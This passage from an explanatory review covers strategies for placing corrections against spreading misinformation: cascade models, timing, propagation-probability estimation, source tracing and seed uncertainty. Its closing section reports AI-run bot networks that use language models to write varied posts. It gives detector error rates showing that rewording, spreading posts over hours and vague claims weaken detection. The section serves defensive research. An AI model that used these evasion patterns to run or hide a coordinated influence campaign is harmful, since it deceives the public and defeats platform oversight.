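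The comparison with simpler rules is better evidence. In that Twitter test, the other methods barely brought the number of misled accounts below 160. Seeding more of the direct neighbours of the false story's seeds sometimes brought no improvement.

### Slower truth and time to read

Speed can break diminishing returns even when each side runs only one campaign and both share the same probabilities. *Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (Simpson, Hashemi and Lakshmanan, 2022) introduces the Temporal Competitive Independent Cascade model, in which the truth can travel more slowly than misinformation and people can take time to decide.

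The model uses meeting probabilities to slow a message down. After an account adopts a message, it tries at each step to meet each neighbour that has not yet adopted one. Once they meet, it has one chance to pass the message on, which succeeds with the usual propagation probability. In the main version, an account spreading the false story meets each neighbour at the first attempt. If the correction's meeting probability is 1/6, it takes six steps on average to cross a link that the false story crosses in one.

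An account that receives a message enters a decision window before adopting either side. The window may last zero steps for someone who reacts to a headline and longer for someone who reads the article. Other contacts can reach the account during this time. When the window closes, the account adopts the false story or the correction at random, with probability proportional to the number of contacts who shared each. If two contacts shared the false story and one shared the correction, the account adopts the correction with probability 1/3.

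Simpson and colleagues also replace the count of saved accounts with a reward. Only accounts that the false story would otherwise have reached can earn it. Suppose an account has a window of four steps and the false story arrives at step 10.

| The correction arrives | Reward |
|---|---|
| By step 5, so that the window closes before the false story arrives | 2 |
| From step 6 to step 14 | 1 |
| At step 15 or later | 0 |

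If the correction keeps the false story from reaching the account, the reward is also 2. The reward is 1 if the account sees both messages in time to compare them, whichever it then adopts. In principle, a placement could therefore score well by showing the correction to many people without persuading them. This hardly mattered on Gnutella, a file-sharing network, where more than 99% of the reward came from accounts with a reward of 2.

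Returns stop diminishing because a shared coin toss ensures that the correction can follow the false story's routes, but not that it arrives in time. In a version of the example with R, X, Y and Z, every link works with certainty for both messages and every decision window is zero, but the correction takes three steps to get from X or Y to Z. A seed at X gives a reward of 2 for X and nothing for Z, because the false story reaches Z through Y at step 2 and the correction arrives at step 3. A seed at Y also gives 2. Seeding both gives 6, because the false story can no longer reach Z. The paper's counterexample has the same diamond shape and rewards.

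General results extend performance guarantees for greedy algorithms to objectives that only roughly have diminishing returns. Simpson and colleagues show that these results guarantee nothing here, because the objective can depart from diminishing returns as much as the theory allows. They use sandwich approximation instead.

The lower bound gives each account the best reward that any single corrective seed would earn there on its own. This leaves out combined effects such as that of X and Y. The upper bound removes the correction's delay on every link that the false story touches. It also raises rewards from 1 to 2 where the two messages' routes overlap. Both bounds have diminishing returns, and a weighted form of reverse sampling finds good seeds for each.

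Across five networks, the ratio of the true reward to the upper bound stayed above 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by 63% gives a guarantee of about 38% of the best possible reward, before allowing for sampling error. This is much weaker than the near-perfect ratios in the multi-campaign tests but more informative, because the reward excludes accounts that were never at risk.

The algorithm also clearly beat simpler methods in most tests. On a network of Douban film reviewers with randomly placed false seeds, however, the best method spread the correction as widely as possible and ignored where the false story was. Scattered false seeds leave fewer parts of a network safe, so a broad campaign may have wasted less effort there.

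### How much wrong timing costs

The factor of six comes from a Twitter study in which true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. In these tests, Simpson and colleagues applied this ratio to every link, although it describes whole cascades, which can also grow slowly because fewer people share the story. They set the decision window to zero for 60% of users, because most people never click the URLs they see on Twitter. For the rest, they used an average reading time of 74 seconds. The false story took an average of 200 seconds to cross a link.

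A corrector will get some of these numbers wrong. Simpson and colleagues therefore added random errors of 5% or 10% to the correction's delay, the decision window, the chance of reading and the false story's speed, and chose the seeds again. They also chose seeds while ignoring timing, which reduces the model to the ordinary competitive cascade. They compared each new set with the original by dividing the number of seeds the two sets share by the number of distinct seeds across the two, so identical sets score 1. The table gives the range of scores for sets of three to twenty seeds.

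| Network | Overlap with 5–10% errors | Overlap with timing ignored | Largest loss of reward with timing ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flixster, 7,600 users of a film site | 0.86–1.00 | 0.50–0.82 | 20% |
| Douban-Book, 23,300 book reviewers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 | 4.6% |

Small errors hardly changed the seeds. Ignoring timing changed more of them, though an overlap of 0.5 between sets of three means only one seed differs. The loss of reward is a more useful measure than the overlap. Assuming that the truth spread as fast as the disinformation, when it was six times slower, reduced the reward by at most a fifth on one network and about a twentieth on the other. An election office without good timing data could therefore use the simpler model and still get most of the benefit, if its network resembles these two.

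Other tests changed the conditions and let the algorithm plan for them. Reducing the correction's average delay on Flixster from six steps per link to one increased the reward, with the largest gains as the correction's speed approached the false story's. Longer decision windows also increased the reward. Raising the share of people who read before reacting made no noticeable difference, because reading rarely took longer than the false story needed to cross a few links.

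In the robustness tests, only the timing was uncertain. The algorithm still had the exact propagation probabilities, which Simpson and colleagues had set, following a common convention, to one divided by the number of links pointing to the receiving account.

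## Getting the propagation probabilities

Placement calculations need a probability for every link, and in most published tests the researchers simply assign one. Two methods that go back to the experiments of Kempe and colleagues are still common. One gives every link the same value, such as 0.01 or 0.1. The other, which Simpson and colleagues followed, gives each link a probability of 1 divided by the receiver's number of incoming links. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, put 0.3 on every link to estimate how far the accounts behind state-backed campaigns could spread a message on Twitter. They wanted to isolate the effect of network position, and report that other values gave consistent results.

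In the fourteen-account network, the choice changes every number but not the ranking. The table assumes that both messages start together and the correction wins ties.

| Probability on each link | Accounts the story reaches, on average | Saved by a seed at A | Saved by a seed at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0103 | 0.0102 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| One over incoming links | 7 | 4 | 3 |

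Every probability in the last row is 1 because accounts A to G each have one incoming link. Account A always comes first because it has one more follower than B, but its lead ranges from 1% to 33%.

The choice of a uniform value can also decide which account ranks higher. Suppose X and Y both follow the rival. X has three followers, who have none, while Y has one follower, who has ten followers. If every link has probability p, a seed at X saves p + 3p² accounts on average and a seed at Y saves p + p² + 10p³. X is better when p is below 0.2 and Y is better above it, so a planner who assumes 0.1 would choose X and one who assumes 0.3 would choose Y.

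### Estimating from sharing logs

A platform can replace these conventions with estimates. The simplest estimate for a link is a success rate. If Ben saw 200 of Ann's posts and reposted 10, the estimate for the link from Ann to Ben is 0.05.

When two of Ben's contacts share the same post, the log may not show which of them persuaded him, but the independent cascade model still allows an estimate. Suppose Ben reposts 10% of what Ann alone shares and 28% of what both Ann and Carl share. The model implies that 1 − 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.28, so p, Carl's probability of persuading Ben, is 0.2. With many accounts, statisticians search for the set of probabilities that makes the whole log most likely.

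Most links have little data. If the true probability that Ben reposts a post is 0.01 and he has seen 50 posts, there is a 61% chance that he has reposted none. The success rate would then be zero, and the false story could never spread along that link in the model, even though it could in reality.

The logs also don't always show the route a message took. Di Marco and colleagues explain that if Ben reposts Ann's message and Dee reposts it after seeing Ben's repost, Twitter's data connect both Ben and Dee directly to Ann. In the running example, such data would connect C, D and E directly to R instead of to A. Seeds at A and B would then look equally useful, because each would appear to save only itself. Researchers infer the missing route by assuming that each person reposted from the account they follow that had shared the message most recently. If no account they follow had shared it, the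 route stays unknown.

Omitting posts that nobody shared causes a larger error, and many datasets omit them because they consist of reposts. Suppose an account with ten followers makes 100 posts, five of which get one repost each. The dataset shows five reposts from 50 chances (five posts seen by ten followers), for a probability of 0.1. Counting all 100 posts, the followers had 1,000 chances, so the true probability is 0.005.

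Zhou, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modelling of information spread using peer-to-peer diffusion patterns*, correct for this with Bayes' rule:

**P(repost) = P(post appears in the data) × P(repost, given that the post appears).**

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The first factor requires a count of everything each user posted, which the researchers had for the blogging site LiveJournal but not for Twitter or its Chinese counterpart Weibo. For those two, they approximated the factor by the share of links that appear in the data at all. This is an upper limit, so the corrected probabilities are probably still too high.

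### Popular accounts and busy followers

To get around the shortage of data on single links, Zhou and Pei pooled links between accounts with similar numbers of connections. On all three platforms, the corrected probability roughly followed a power law,

**p = c × s^α × r^β,**

where s is the number of accounts that follow the sharer, r is the number that the receiver follows, and c is a constant. On LiveJournal, where friendship is mutual, both are numbers of friends.

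| Platform | Reposts | Users in the network | α (sharer) | β (receiver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal, 2010–11 | 721,547 | 9.6 million | −1.22 | 0.29 |
| Weibo | 9,019,288 | 8.0 million | −0.05 | −0.46 |
| Twitter, posts on the Higgs boson, 2012 | 43,099 | 0.46 million | −0.25 | −0.74 |

A negative α means each follower of a well-connected account is less likely to repost what it posts. Zhou and Pei suggest that news from a popular account seems too widely known to be worth passing on, or that its followers receive too much to respond to all of it.

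If an account has ten times as many followers, each follower's probability of reposting falls by 94% on LiveJournal, 44% on Twitter and 11% on Weibo. With the tenfold audience, the account therefore gets about 5.6 times as many direct reposts on Twitter and 8.9 times as many on Weibo, but 40% fewer on LiveJournal. Choosing popular accounts as corrective seeds would have made some sense on Twitter and Weibo and very little on LiveJournal, before considering where the false story was.

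The exponents can also be used to check the conventions. A uniform probability sets both exponents to 0. Dividing by incoming links sets α to 0 and β to −1. This is fairly close for Weibo and Twitter, though β is too steep, but for LiveJournal β has the wrong sign.

Zhou and Pei then simulated two million cascades per platform with each set of probabilities. The corrected probabilities produced cascades much closer in size and depth to the real ones. Cascades simulated with the uncorrected or uniform probabilities grew far too large. The uniform model was at a disadvantage because its single probability came from the uncorrected data, so much of the improvement may come from counting the failures, and less from the power law.

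### Two numbers for each account

Connection counts don't measure how persuasive or how easily persuaded each person is. *Predicting peer-to-peer and collective social contagion from individual behaviour* (Zhou, Lü and colleagues, 2021) estimates both traits. It assumes that the probability on a link equals the sharer's influence times the receiver's susceptibility. This requires two numbers per account instead of one per link. For the Weibo network above, with 8 million users and 700 million links, that means estimating 16 million numbers instead of 700 million.

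Influence and susceptibility have to be estimated together. If two accounts get the same number of reposts, the one whose reposters rarely repost anybody else must be more influential. But how often those reposters repost depends on the influence of the other accounts they see. The algorithm starts with the same value for everyone and alternately updates influence and susceptibility until the values settle.

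Zhou, Lü and colleagues applied it to four datasets from Twitter and Weibo, with between 1 million and 72 million reposts. They divided each dataset into six periods and used the traits from one period to predict how often people would repost each other in the next. The product of the two traits predicted this better than either trait alone or the number of connections. In all four datasets, accounts reposted by more people tended to have less influence on each of them, consistent with the negative α. But the test included only pairs with at least three earlier reposts, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the first repost between two people.

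Simulations on twelve networks, six synthetic and six real, show roughly how much spread a planner loses by ignoring these traits. An algorithm picked 100 seeds for a single message, first with the correct probabilities and then with conventional ones. The seeds picked with conventional probabilities produced 21.7% less spread on average, and only 19.8% of them matched the first set. For the independent cascade model with a uniform probability, the loss was 12.5% and the overlap 15.4%, so quite different sets of seeds can do almost equally well. The traits were artificial, even on the real networks, and followed several assumed patterns.

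All of this evidence concerns one message at a time. Deciding where to place a correction also requires propagation probabilities for the correction itself. If these differ from the false story's probabilities, the greedy algorithm's guarantee can fail. There are also fewer records of corrections from which to estimate them.

### How much an error matters

Suppose everyone who shares a story exposes ten new people to it, and each of them shares it with probability p. The first sharer leads to 10p others on average, they lead to (10p)² more, and so on. The expected number of sharers, including the first, is 1/(1 − 10p).

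At a propagation probability of p = 0.08, the expected cascade size is 5 people, and at 0.09 it is 10. At 0.10 the expected size is infinite, and above that a cascade can grow until it runs out of people. Even at p = 0.11, however, about four stories in five die out.

The branching number, 10p, is the average number of further shares each share produces. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) measured it at 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for tweets containing web links in October 2010. The second sample overrepresented large cascades, so its figure may be too high.

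These values imply that a single retweet leads to totals of 1.9 and 10 retweets respectively, counting itself. If the estimate of 0.90 is off by 5% in either direction, the total could be from 6.9 to 18. The same relative error at 0.46 hardly changes the total.

Setting the probability on each link to one divided by the receiving account's number of incoming links puts a network close to the threshold. The probabilities on the links into each account then add up to 1, so the average account passes the message to about one other. Gleeson and colleagues found that a probability inversely proportional to the number of accounts a person follows fitted their data better than a uniform one. This supports dividing by the number of incoming links, but matching their branching numbers would require a numerator of about 0.46 or 0.90 instead of 1.

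An error in the size of a cascade need not change the best seed, as the first table showed. Errors that affect some links more than others are more likely to change it. In the running example, if the probability from R to A is 0.3 and from R to B is 0.9, with the other links still at 0.5, a seed at A saves 0.3 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.75 accounts and a seed at B saves 0.9 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.8, more than twice as many.

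A much smaller difference would have been enough, since B overtakes A once R's probability of reaching B is more than 25% higher than its probability of reaching A. Estimates from sharing logs are often too imprecise to detect a difference of that size. For example, ten reposts in 200 chances give an estimate of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.025 to 0.09. If each sharer exposes ten people, the expected cascade is 1.3 people at the low end of that interval and 10 at the high end.

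### Why the probabilities change

The probabilities probably change from one story to the next, so more data may not narrow the interval. People who repost someone's football news may ignore the same person's views on voting. Zhou and Pei leave open whether even similar topics on one platform spread in the same way. An election office facing a new rumour about polling hours has to estimate the probabilities from older stories about something else.

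Repeated exposure can change propagation probabilities while a single story spreads. If one contact persuades Ben with probability 0.1, the independent cascade model predicts 0.19 for two contacts. But a second contact might make the story seem confirmed and raise the probability to 0.3. The model would then underestimate the danger to accounts that the story can reach by several routes. Zhou and Pei cite an experiment with Twitter bots in which models with this kind of reinforcement explained sharing better than independent cascades did. They object that the comparison gave every link the same probability, so it remains unsettled which kind of model fits better.

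Ranking algorithms affect whether Ben sees Ann's post in the first place. The probability on the link between them is the chance that he sees her post multiplied by the chance that he shares it once he has seen it. If he sees a fifth of her posts and shares a quarter of those, the probability is 0.05. If the ranking changes and he sees twice as many of her posts, the probability rises to 0.10, although neither of them has changed their behaviour. With ten followers per sharer, that would take a story from an expected total of two sharers, including the first, to the threshold at which each sharer leads to one more on average.

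Recommendation feeds show people posts from accounts they do not follow, so the follower graph has no link for these exposures. TikTok's main feed works largely this way, as does part of the "For You" feed on X. Zhou and Pei removed every repost by someone who did not follow the sharer, so their probabilities exclude this kind of spread.

In the running example, a recommendation could make the hub H a useful place for a correction. Suppose the feed shows R's story to H, and H adopts it with probability q. A corrective seed at H then saves H with probability q and each of its five followers with probability 0.5q, for an expected total of 3.5q accounts. If q is above about 0.36, this is more than the 1.25 accounts that a seed at A saves. A planner who uses only the follower graph would still give H a value of zero.

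Adding a link from R to H would repair the calculation if the feed's behaviour were fixed. But feeds often promote posts that are already doing well, so the chance that H sees the story depends on what other accounts have done. The planner can no longer toss one independent coin per link in advance. Diminishing returns may also fail. Suppose every link is certain to work, and once either A or B shares the story, the feed shows it to H, who adopts it. A seed at A saves four accounts and a seed at B saves three, but neither alone protects H. Seeds at both save thirteen accounts, because those seven are joined by H and its five followers, who never see the story.

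AI can raise the probability that a message is shared by making it easier to try many versions. Di Marco and colleagues note that large language models lower the cost of producing convincing content and running realistic accounts. Suppose a campaign posts three versions of a story with probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, then drops the two that spread less. If each sharer exposes ten people, the average probability of 0.09 implies an expected cascade of ten people, but the remaining version is above the threshold of 0.1, where a cascade can keep growing. A corrector who relies on averages from past messages will therefore underestimate the spread of a campaign that keeps only its most successful versions.

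The corrector could re-estimate the probabilities from the first hours of the current story. That takes time, and in the running example a two-step delay makes the best seeds useless.

### Learning placements from past cases

If the probabilities are hard to estimate, a corrector might try to learn directly from earlier cases which seeds work. Tong (2020), in *StratLearner*, assumes a known network and a record of past rival seed sets, each paired with a good set of corrective seeds. The method has four steps:

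1. Generate several hundred random subgraphs of the network, for instance by keeping each link with probability 0.01.
2. In each subgraph, use the distance rule to count the accounts that a given set of corrective seeds would save.
3. Give each subgraph a weight, chosen so that the successful seeds from past cases get higher total scores than other possible seeds.
4. When a new false story appears, run the greedy algorithm on the weighted score.

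The subgraphs serve as live-edge graphs, and the weights replace the unknown probabilities. The score has diminishing returns because no weight is negative. Tong proves that enough random subgraphs, with the right weights, can approximate the true number of saved accounts as closely as desired.

On three artificial networks of 512 to 1,024 accounts, with 1,600 subgraphs, the method saved between 81% and 92% as many accounts as an algorithm that knew the probabilities. It needed few past cases, since increasing the number from 270 to 2,160 made little difference. On a Facebook network of 4,039 accounts, with only 100 subgraphs, it reached 72.5%. The much simpler rule of choosing the accounts with the most links reached 65.6% there, so the method's gain was modest.

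Another of Tong's tests shows how much knowing the propagation probabilities would help. On the artificial networks, the method reached 71% to 73% with 100 subgraphs drawn at random, and 96% or more when Tong generated the 100 subgraphs from the true probabilities and transmission times.

The training data are the weak point. Tong simulated the cases and computed the corrective seeds with the hybrid algorithm of Tong and Du, which was given the model. A fact-checking group has no comparable archive of near-optimal corrections, only a record of what it tried and perhaps how far each story spread. All the simulated cases also shared one set of probabilities, so the tests give little evidence of how the method would perform on a platform whose feed has changed since the cases were collected.

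*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) shows a mathematical limit on how well a planner can choose seeds from ordinary records. The planner sees many sets of seeds, each with its score, and wants to find the best set. For coverage problems, which include placement when both messages have the same propagation probabilities, no method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score from a manageable number of samples, whatever distribution the samples come from. This is true even though the scores of typical sets are easy to predict and the greedy algorithm works well when the planner can ask for the score of any set.

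The proof uses an example in which one good group of candidates is hidden among several bad ones. Small samples contain so few members of any group that good and bad candidates score the same. Large samples include enough other candidates to cover everything, which masks the difference. Only a set of mostly good candidates would reveal it, and such a set almost never appears in the recorded data. The limit also applies to placing corrections, because the network that Budak and colleagues built from the set cover problem turns coverage problems into placement problems.

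This result describes the worst case, which better records can avoid. Balkanski, Immorlica and Singer (2017), in *The Importance of Communities for Learning to Influence*, point out that learning can sometimes be accurate enough given many complete logs of who tried to influence whom at every step, though logs with gaps may not suffice. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) shows that a guarantee can be possible when samples reveal the structure of the coverage, though not for every way of drawing them.

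A network's community structure can help too. Balkanski, Immorlica and Singer rank accounts by how much reach each adds, on average, to a random set of seeds. They then go down the list and drop any account that adds much less when a higher-ranked account is already in the set, since the two probably belong to the same community. In a standard random model of networks with communities, the reach of the chosen accounts is within a constant factor of the best possible. The method maximizes the reach of a single message, so a corrector would have to adapt it to count saved accounts.

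### Choosing seeds for a range of probabilities

A corrector who cannot estimate the probabilities precisely can choose seeds that do reasonably well across a range of them. For the two settings already worked out in the running example, regret is the number of accounts lost by not choosing the best seed for the true setting.

| | R reaches A and B with probability 0.5 each | R reaches A with 0.3 and B with 0.9 | Largest regret |
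|---|---|---|---|
| Seed at A | Saves 1.25, regret 0 | Saves 0.75, regret 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Seed at B | Saves 1.0, regret 0.25 | Saves 1.8, regret 0 | 0.25 |

A cautious planner picks B, which risks losing only a quarter of an account. B also has the better worst case, because it saves at least 1.0 accounts, compared with 0.75 for A. A planner who wants to maximise the average should choose A only if the first setting is more than 81% likely.

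Scoring seeds by their worst case can make the greedy algorithm fail when there are several seeds to place. Suppose the story is certain to reach one of A and B and never reaches the other, but the planner does not know which. The remaining links still have probability 0.5. Any single seed saves nobody in at least one of the two settings, so every candidate's worst-case score is zero and the greedy algorithm cannot rank A or B above H. Seeding both A and B would save at least two accounts in either setting.

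The planner can get around this by setting a target, say two saved accounts, and capping the score in each setting at that target. The average of the capped scores has diminishing returns. A and B now score 1 each and H scores zero, so greedy picks A and B. In larger problems, greedy may need more than k seeds to reach a target that the best k seeds could reach, but the number it needs, as a multiple of k, grows only logarithmically.

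A planner still has to choose the range. If every probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for every placement would be that the story never spreads and the correction saves nobody. Confidence intervals from sharing logs give a narrower range, which the planner can widen for a new topic or a recent change to the feed. The settings should also include links that recommendations might create. Otherwise H will score zero in every setting, however wide the intervals on the other links are.

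## Finding the rival's seeds in time

So far, we have assumed that the corrector knows which accounts started the false story. In practice, someone must first notice the story, decide that it is false and trace it to the accounts spreading it, while there are still people to protect.

A mistake about the source can make a correction useless. Suppose an election office believes that R started the story in the fourteen-account network, but the hub H actually started it. The story then reaches 2.5 of H's five followers on average. Seeds at A and B save no accounts, because no route leads from H to their part of the network. The best single seed would have been one of H's followers, which would have saved 0.5 accounts on average.

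If the office is unsure whether H or R is the source, it can compare how many accounts each seed would save on average. Let h be the probability that H is the source and 1 − h the probability that R is. A seed at A saves 1.25 × (1 − h) accounts on average, and a seed at one of H's followers saves 0.5 × h. A is the better choice unless h is above about 0.71. Even if H is twice as likely as R to be the source, the office should still guard R's branch, because a correct guess there saves 1.25 accounts instead of 0.5.

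### Noticing the story and judging it false

Readers are often the first to object to a misleading post. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that misleading posts received their first fact-checking reply after a median of six minutes. A single reply is weak evidence that a post will get a community note. Within two hours, 99% of posts that later displayed a note had such a reply, but so did 79% of posts that never received one. The number of replies separates the two groups better, with a median of 15.5 for posts that later displayed a note and 4 for posts without one, but those counts were taken almost ten hours after publication.

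Many users also ask Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) analyzes 47,899 such questions from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If Grok's verdicts are right, a corrector who treated all of these posts as false would be wrong about half the time.

Grok answered after a median of 59 seconds, but its reliability is harder to establish. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. An election office can more easily check a rumour about polling hours, because it sets the hours.

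### Tracing the story back

A corrector with a complete, current list of who shared the story and when could plan placements from that list alone, without knowing the original source. This works because, in the model, each account tries to pass the story to each neighbour only once, right after adopting it, so the accounts that adopted it at the latest step act as a new rival seed set. If the list has gaps, knowing the source helps to fill them.

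Platform logs usually show who wrote a reposted message, but they are less helpful when people retype a claim, post a screenshot or bring the story from another service. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. Only 48% of forwards came from channels in the collection, even though they had added the 50 outside channels that their first group forwarded most. Someone monitoring those 195 channels would have had no record of how the other forwarded posts spread before they arrived.

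Source detection methods estimate who started a story from a map of the network and a list of the accounts that hold it. Suppose only Ann, Ben and Carl hold the story, and they sit next to each other in that order on a long chain of friends. If Ben started it, it could have reached either Ann or Carl first. If Ann started it, it must have reached Ben and then Carl, and if Carl started it, it must have reached Ben and then Ann. If these four orders are equally likely, Ben is the source with probability 0.5, and Ann and Carl with probability 0.25 each. Rumour centrality ranks accounts by the number of possible orders that start with them.

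For a chain of five holders, the middle account is still the best guess, but its probability is only 6/16, or 37.5%. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2015) notes in its summary of such methods that the chance of finding the source on a chain keeps falling as the story spreads, while on some branching networks it stays above a fixed level. Another method picks the Jordan centre, the account that needs the fewest links to reach its most distant fellow holder. With high probability, this account is within a limited number of links of the source, however many people hold the story. Timestamps from a few monitored accounts can narrow the search further.

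An estimate that lands near the true source may still be too inaccurate for placing a correction. If the office in the running example mistakes A for the source, it will rule out A as a corrective seed and choose C, D or E instead. That seed saves 0.25 accounts, whereas a seed at A would have saved 1.25.

These methods also assume that the story spread outwards through ordinary reposting. Fanti and colleagues, who wanted to protect people posting sensitive messages under authoritarian rule, prove that a different spreading pattern can make everyone who has a message almost equally likely to be its source. An observer who knows only which people have the message can then do little better than guess at random. The exact result applies to an infinite network in which everyone has the same number of contacts, but simulations on part of Facebook's network came close to it. The messaging system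 has to control how the message travels, so ordinary reposting would not produce this pattern. Even so, a corrector facing a deliberate campaign can't assume that the story began at the centre of its spread.

### Filling the gaps in the data

A corrector who cannot see every account can try to infer which of the hidden ones have the story. In the running example, the story can reach C only through A, so if C has it, A must too. If C does not have it after the story has finished spreading, the probability that A has it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If none of C, D and E has it, that probability falls to 1/9.

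Larger networks have many routes between accounts. In their 2011 study, Budak and colleagues dealt with this by using random spanning trees, which keep just enough links to leave a single route between any two accounts. In each tree, every account on the route from the source to a known holder would also have to hold the story. Accounts that appear on such routes in many trees are therefore likely holders. The corrector predicts the hidden states this way, then chooses seeds as if the predictions were facts.

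Budak and colleagues report that this approach tolerated about 90% missing data before performance began to fall. In a network of 20,000 accounts, seeing about 2,000 would therefore be nearly as good as seeing them all. With still more data missing, the chosen seeds achieved about 75% of what full information would have allowed.

The test was easier than a real investigation. One account started each false story, so every holder had to trace back to that account, and each sighting was strong evidence about the accounts in between. If dozens of accounts post the story independently, a holder may have got it from any of them. The algorithm also had the complete friendship graph. If a story travelled through a recommendation feed or a private group, the trees would fill in the wrong accounts. Finally, the 10% of accounts whose states were visible were spread across the network. Real gaps in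 visibility tend to cover whole regions, such as another platform. If everything around H is hidden, no number of sightings near R will show that H is also spreading the story.

The 75% is also relative to what a corrector with complete information could achieve starting at the same moment. If the false story has already reached most of its audience by then, 75% of what is still achievable may be very little.

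### Using a probability for each account

Instead of guessing one seed set, a corrector can give each account v a probability s(v) of being a starting account. Furutani and colleagues do this for prebunking, in which people receive a warning before the false story starts. They assume that accounts become seeds independently, so the probability of a particular seed set S is

**P(S) = ∏ s(v) for v in S × ∏ (1 − s(v)) for v not in S.**

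The fourteen-account network has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible seed sets, and a platform has far too many to list. Furutani and colleagues avoid listing them by adding one imaginary account, called a dummy node, with a link to every real account. The dummy is the only seed, and its link to each real account v has propagation probability s(v). At the first step, the story spreads from the dummy to a random group of real accounts, and each possible group has the probability given by the formula. An algorithm written for one known seed can then run on the enlarged network.

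Suppose s(R) is 0.6, s(H) is 0.4 and every other account has probability zero. A seed at A is worth 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, a seed at B is worth 0.6, and a seed at one of H's followers is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With two seeds, the corrector maximises the average by choosing A and B, even though this leaves H's branch unguarded.

The construction needs two changes to model corrections. The false story takes one step to get from the dummy to the real starting accounts, so the correction's delay must be one step longer. The false story must also win any tie at that first step. Otherwise, a corrective seed at R would appear to save R from a story that R wrote.

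A similar problem affects the original version. In the prebunking model, an account that receives the false story may reject it and share a correction instead. Starting accounts always spread the falsehood when the seeds are known, but with the dummy node they receive it like any other account and may reject it. The two formulations therefore match only if the starting accounts are certain to believe the story, although Furutani and colleagues call them equivalent. The dummy version suits ordinary users who pick up a rumour elsewhere better than it suits a propagandist.

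The corrector now needs to know how likely each account is to start a false story, rather than who started this one. It can estimate this from an account's past behaviour, unless the account is newly created and has no record. For example, if an account started 3 of the last 100 false stories about voting, its probability might be 0.03.

The independence assumption is also wrong for a coordinated campaign. If ten accounts always act together and start one story in ten, each has a probability of 0.1. The formula then gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten start the same story, when the real chance is one in ten. A corrector can avoid this error by sampling whole groups of accounts, for example from earlier campaigns, instead of sampling each account separately. Diminishing returns still hold, but the corrector must now know which accounts work together.

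### Detecting accounts run by AI

Coordinated accounts used to reveal their coordination by posting the same text or links at the same time. As *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) explains, detectors generally look for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. AI can give each account its own wording and personality, which removes much of that similarity.

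The early evidence was mixed. Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. It reports that coordination patterns exposed the accounts, but classifiers designed to recognise AI-written text could not tell them from human ones. In *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022), Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues used behaviour rather than text to separate Russian trolls from ordinary users, with an AUC of 91%. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen campaign account higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

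Antonakaki and Ioannidis report more detailed error rates. They added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 AI-run channels to their real Telegram data, without posting anything on Telegram. They therefore knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign is easy to spot | AUC when it is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
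| Timing | 0.95–0.97 for posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims without such names |
| Similar meaning, across languages | 1.00 at four campaign posts per channel per day | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post per day |

Comparing meanings works much better than the other methods, and it found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language. However, an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 is less useful when campaigns are rare. For the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

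A corrector who wants a nearly complete rival seed set will face more false alarms. When the detector caught eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of the roughly 195 ordinary channels. That is about 32 false alarms, or four for every campaign channel caught. If only one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign and the error rates stayed the same, there would be more than 200 false alarms for every campaign account caught.

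The false alarms were also spread unevenly across groups. The detector flagged 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same news agencies post similar content, so they resemble a campaign. Their followers may be the people a correction needs to reach. If a planner wrongly enters such a channel as a rival seed, the planner can no longer ask it to carry the correction.

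Flagging an ordinary channel by mistake matters less for placement than for enforcement if the channel has repeated the false story. In a simulated version of Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that some of the ordinary channels flagged by the detector had picked up the campaign's story and repeated it. Suspending those channels as fake would be unjust, but including them in the cascade model is correct, because the model only requires a list of who holds the false story.

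Testing against an artificial background can make detection look harder than it is. In that simulation, where AI agents played the ordinary channels too, the meaning-based detector scored an AUC of only about 0.6 on a campaign it had identified perfectly in real data. The agents wrote such similar posts that the typical ordinary channel looked about 40 times more coordinated than its real counterpart. The campaign channels also posted more everyday material than they had in the real data, which hid them better. Tests with artificial campaigns can also make detection look too easy, since real operations may use older accounts, employ people and adapt when platforms find them.

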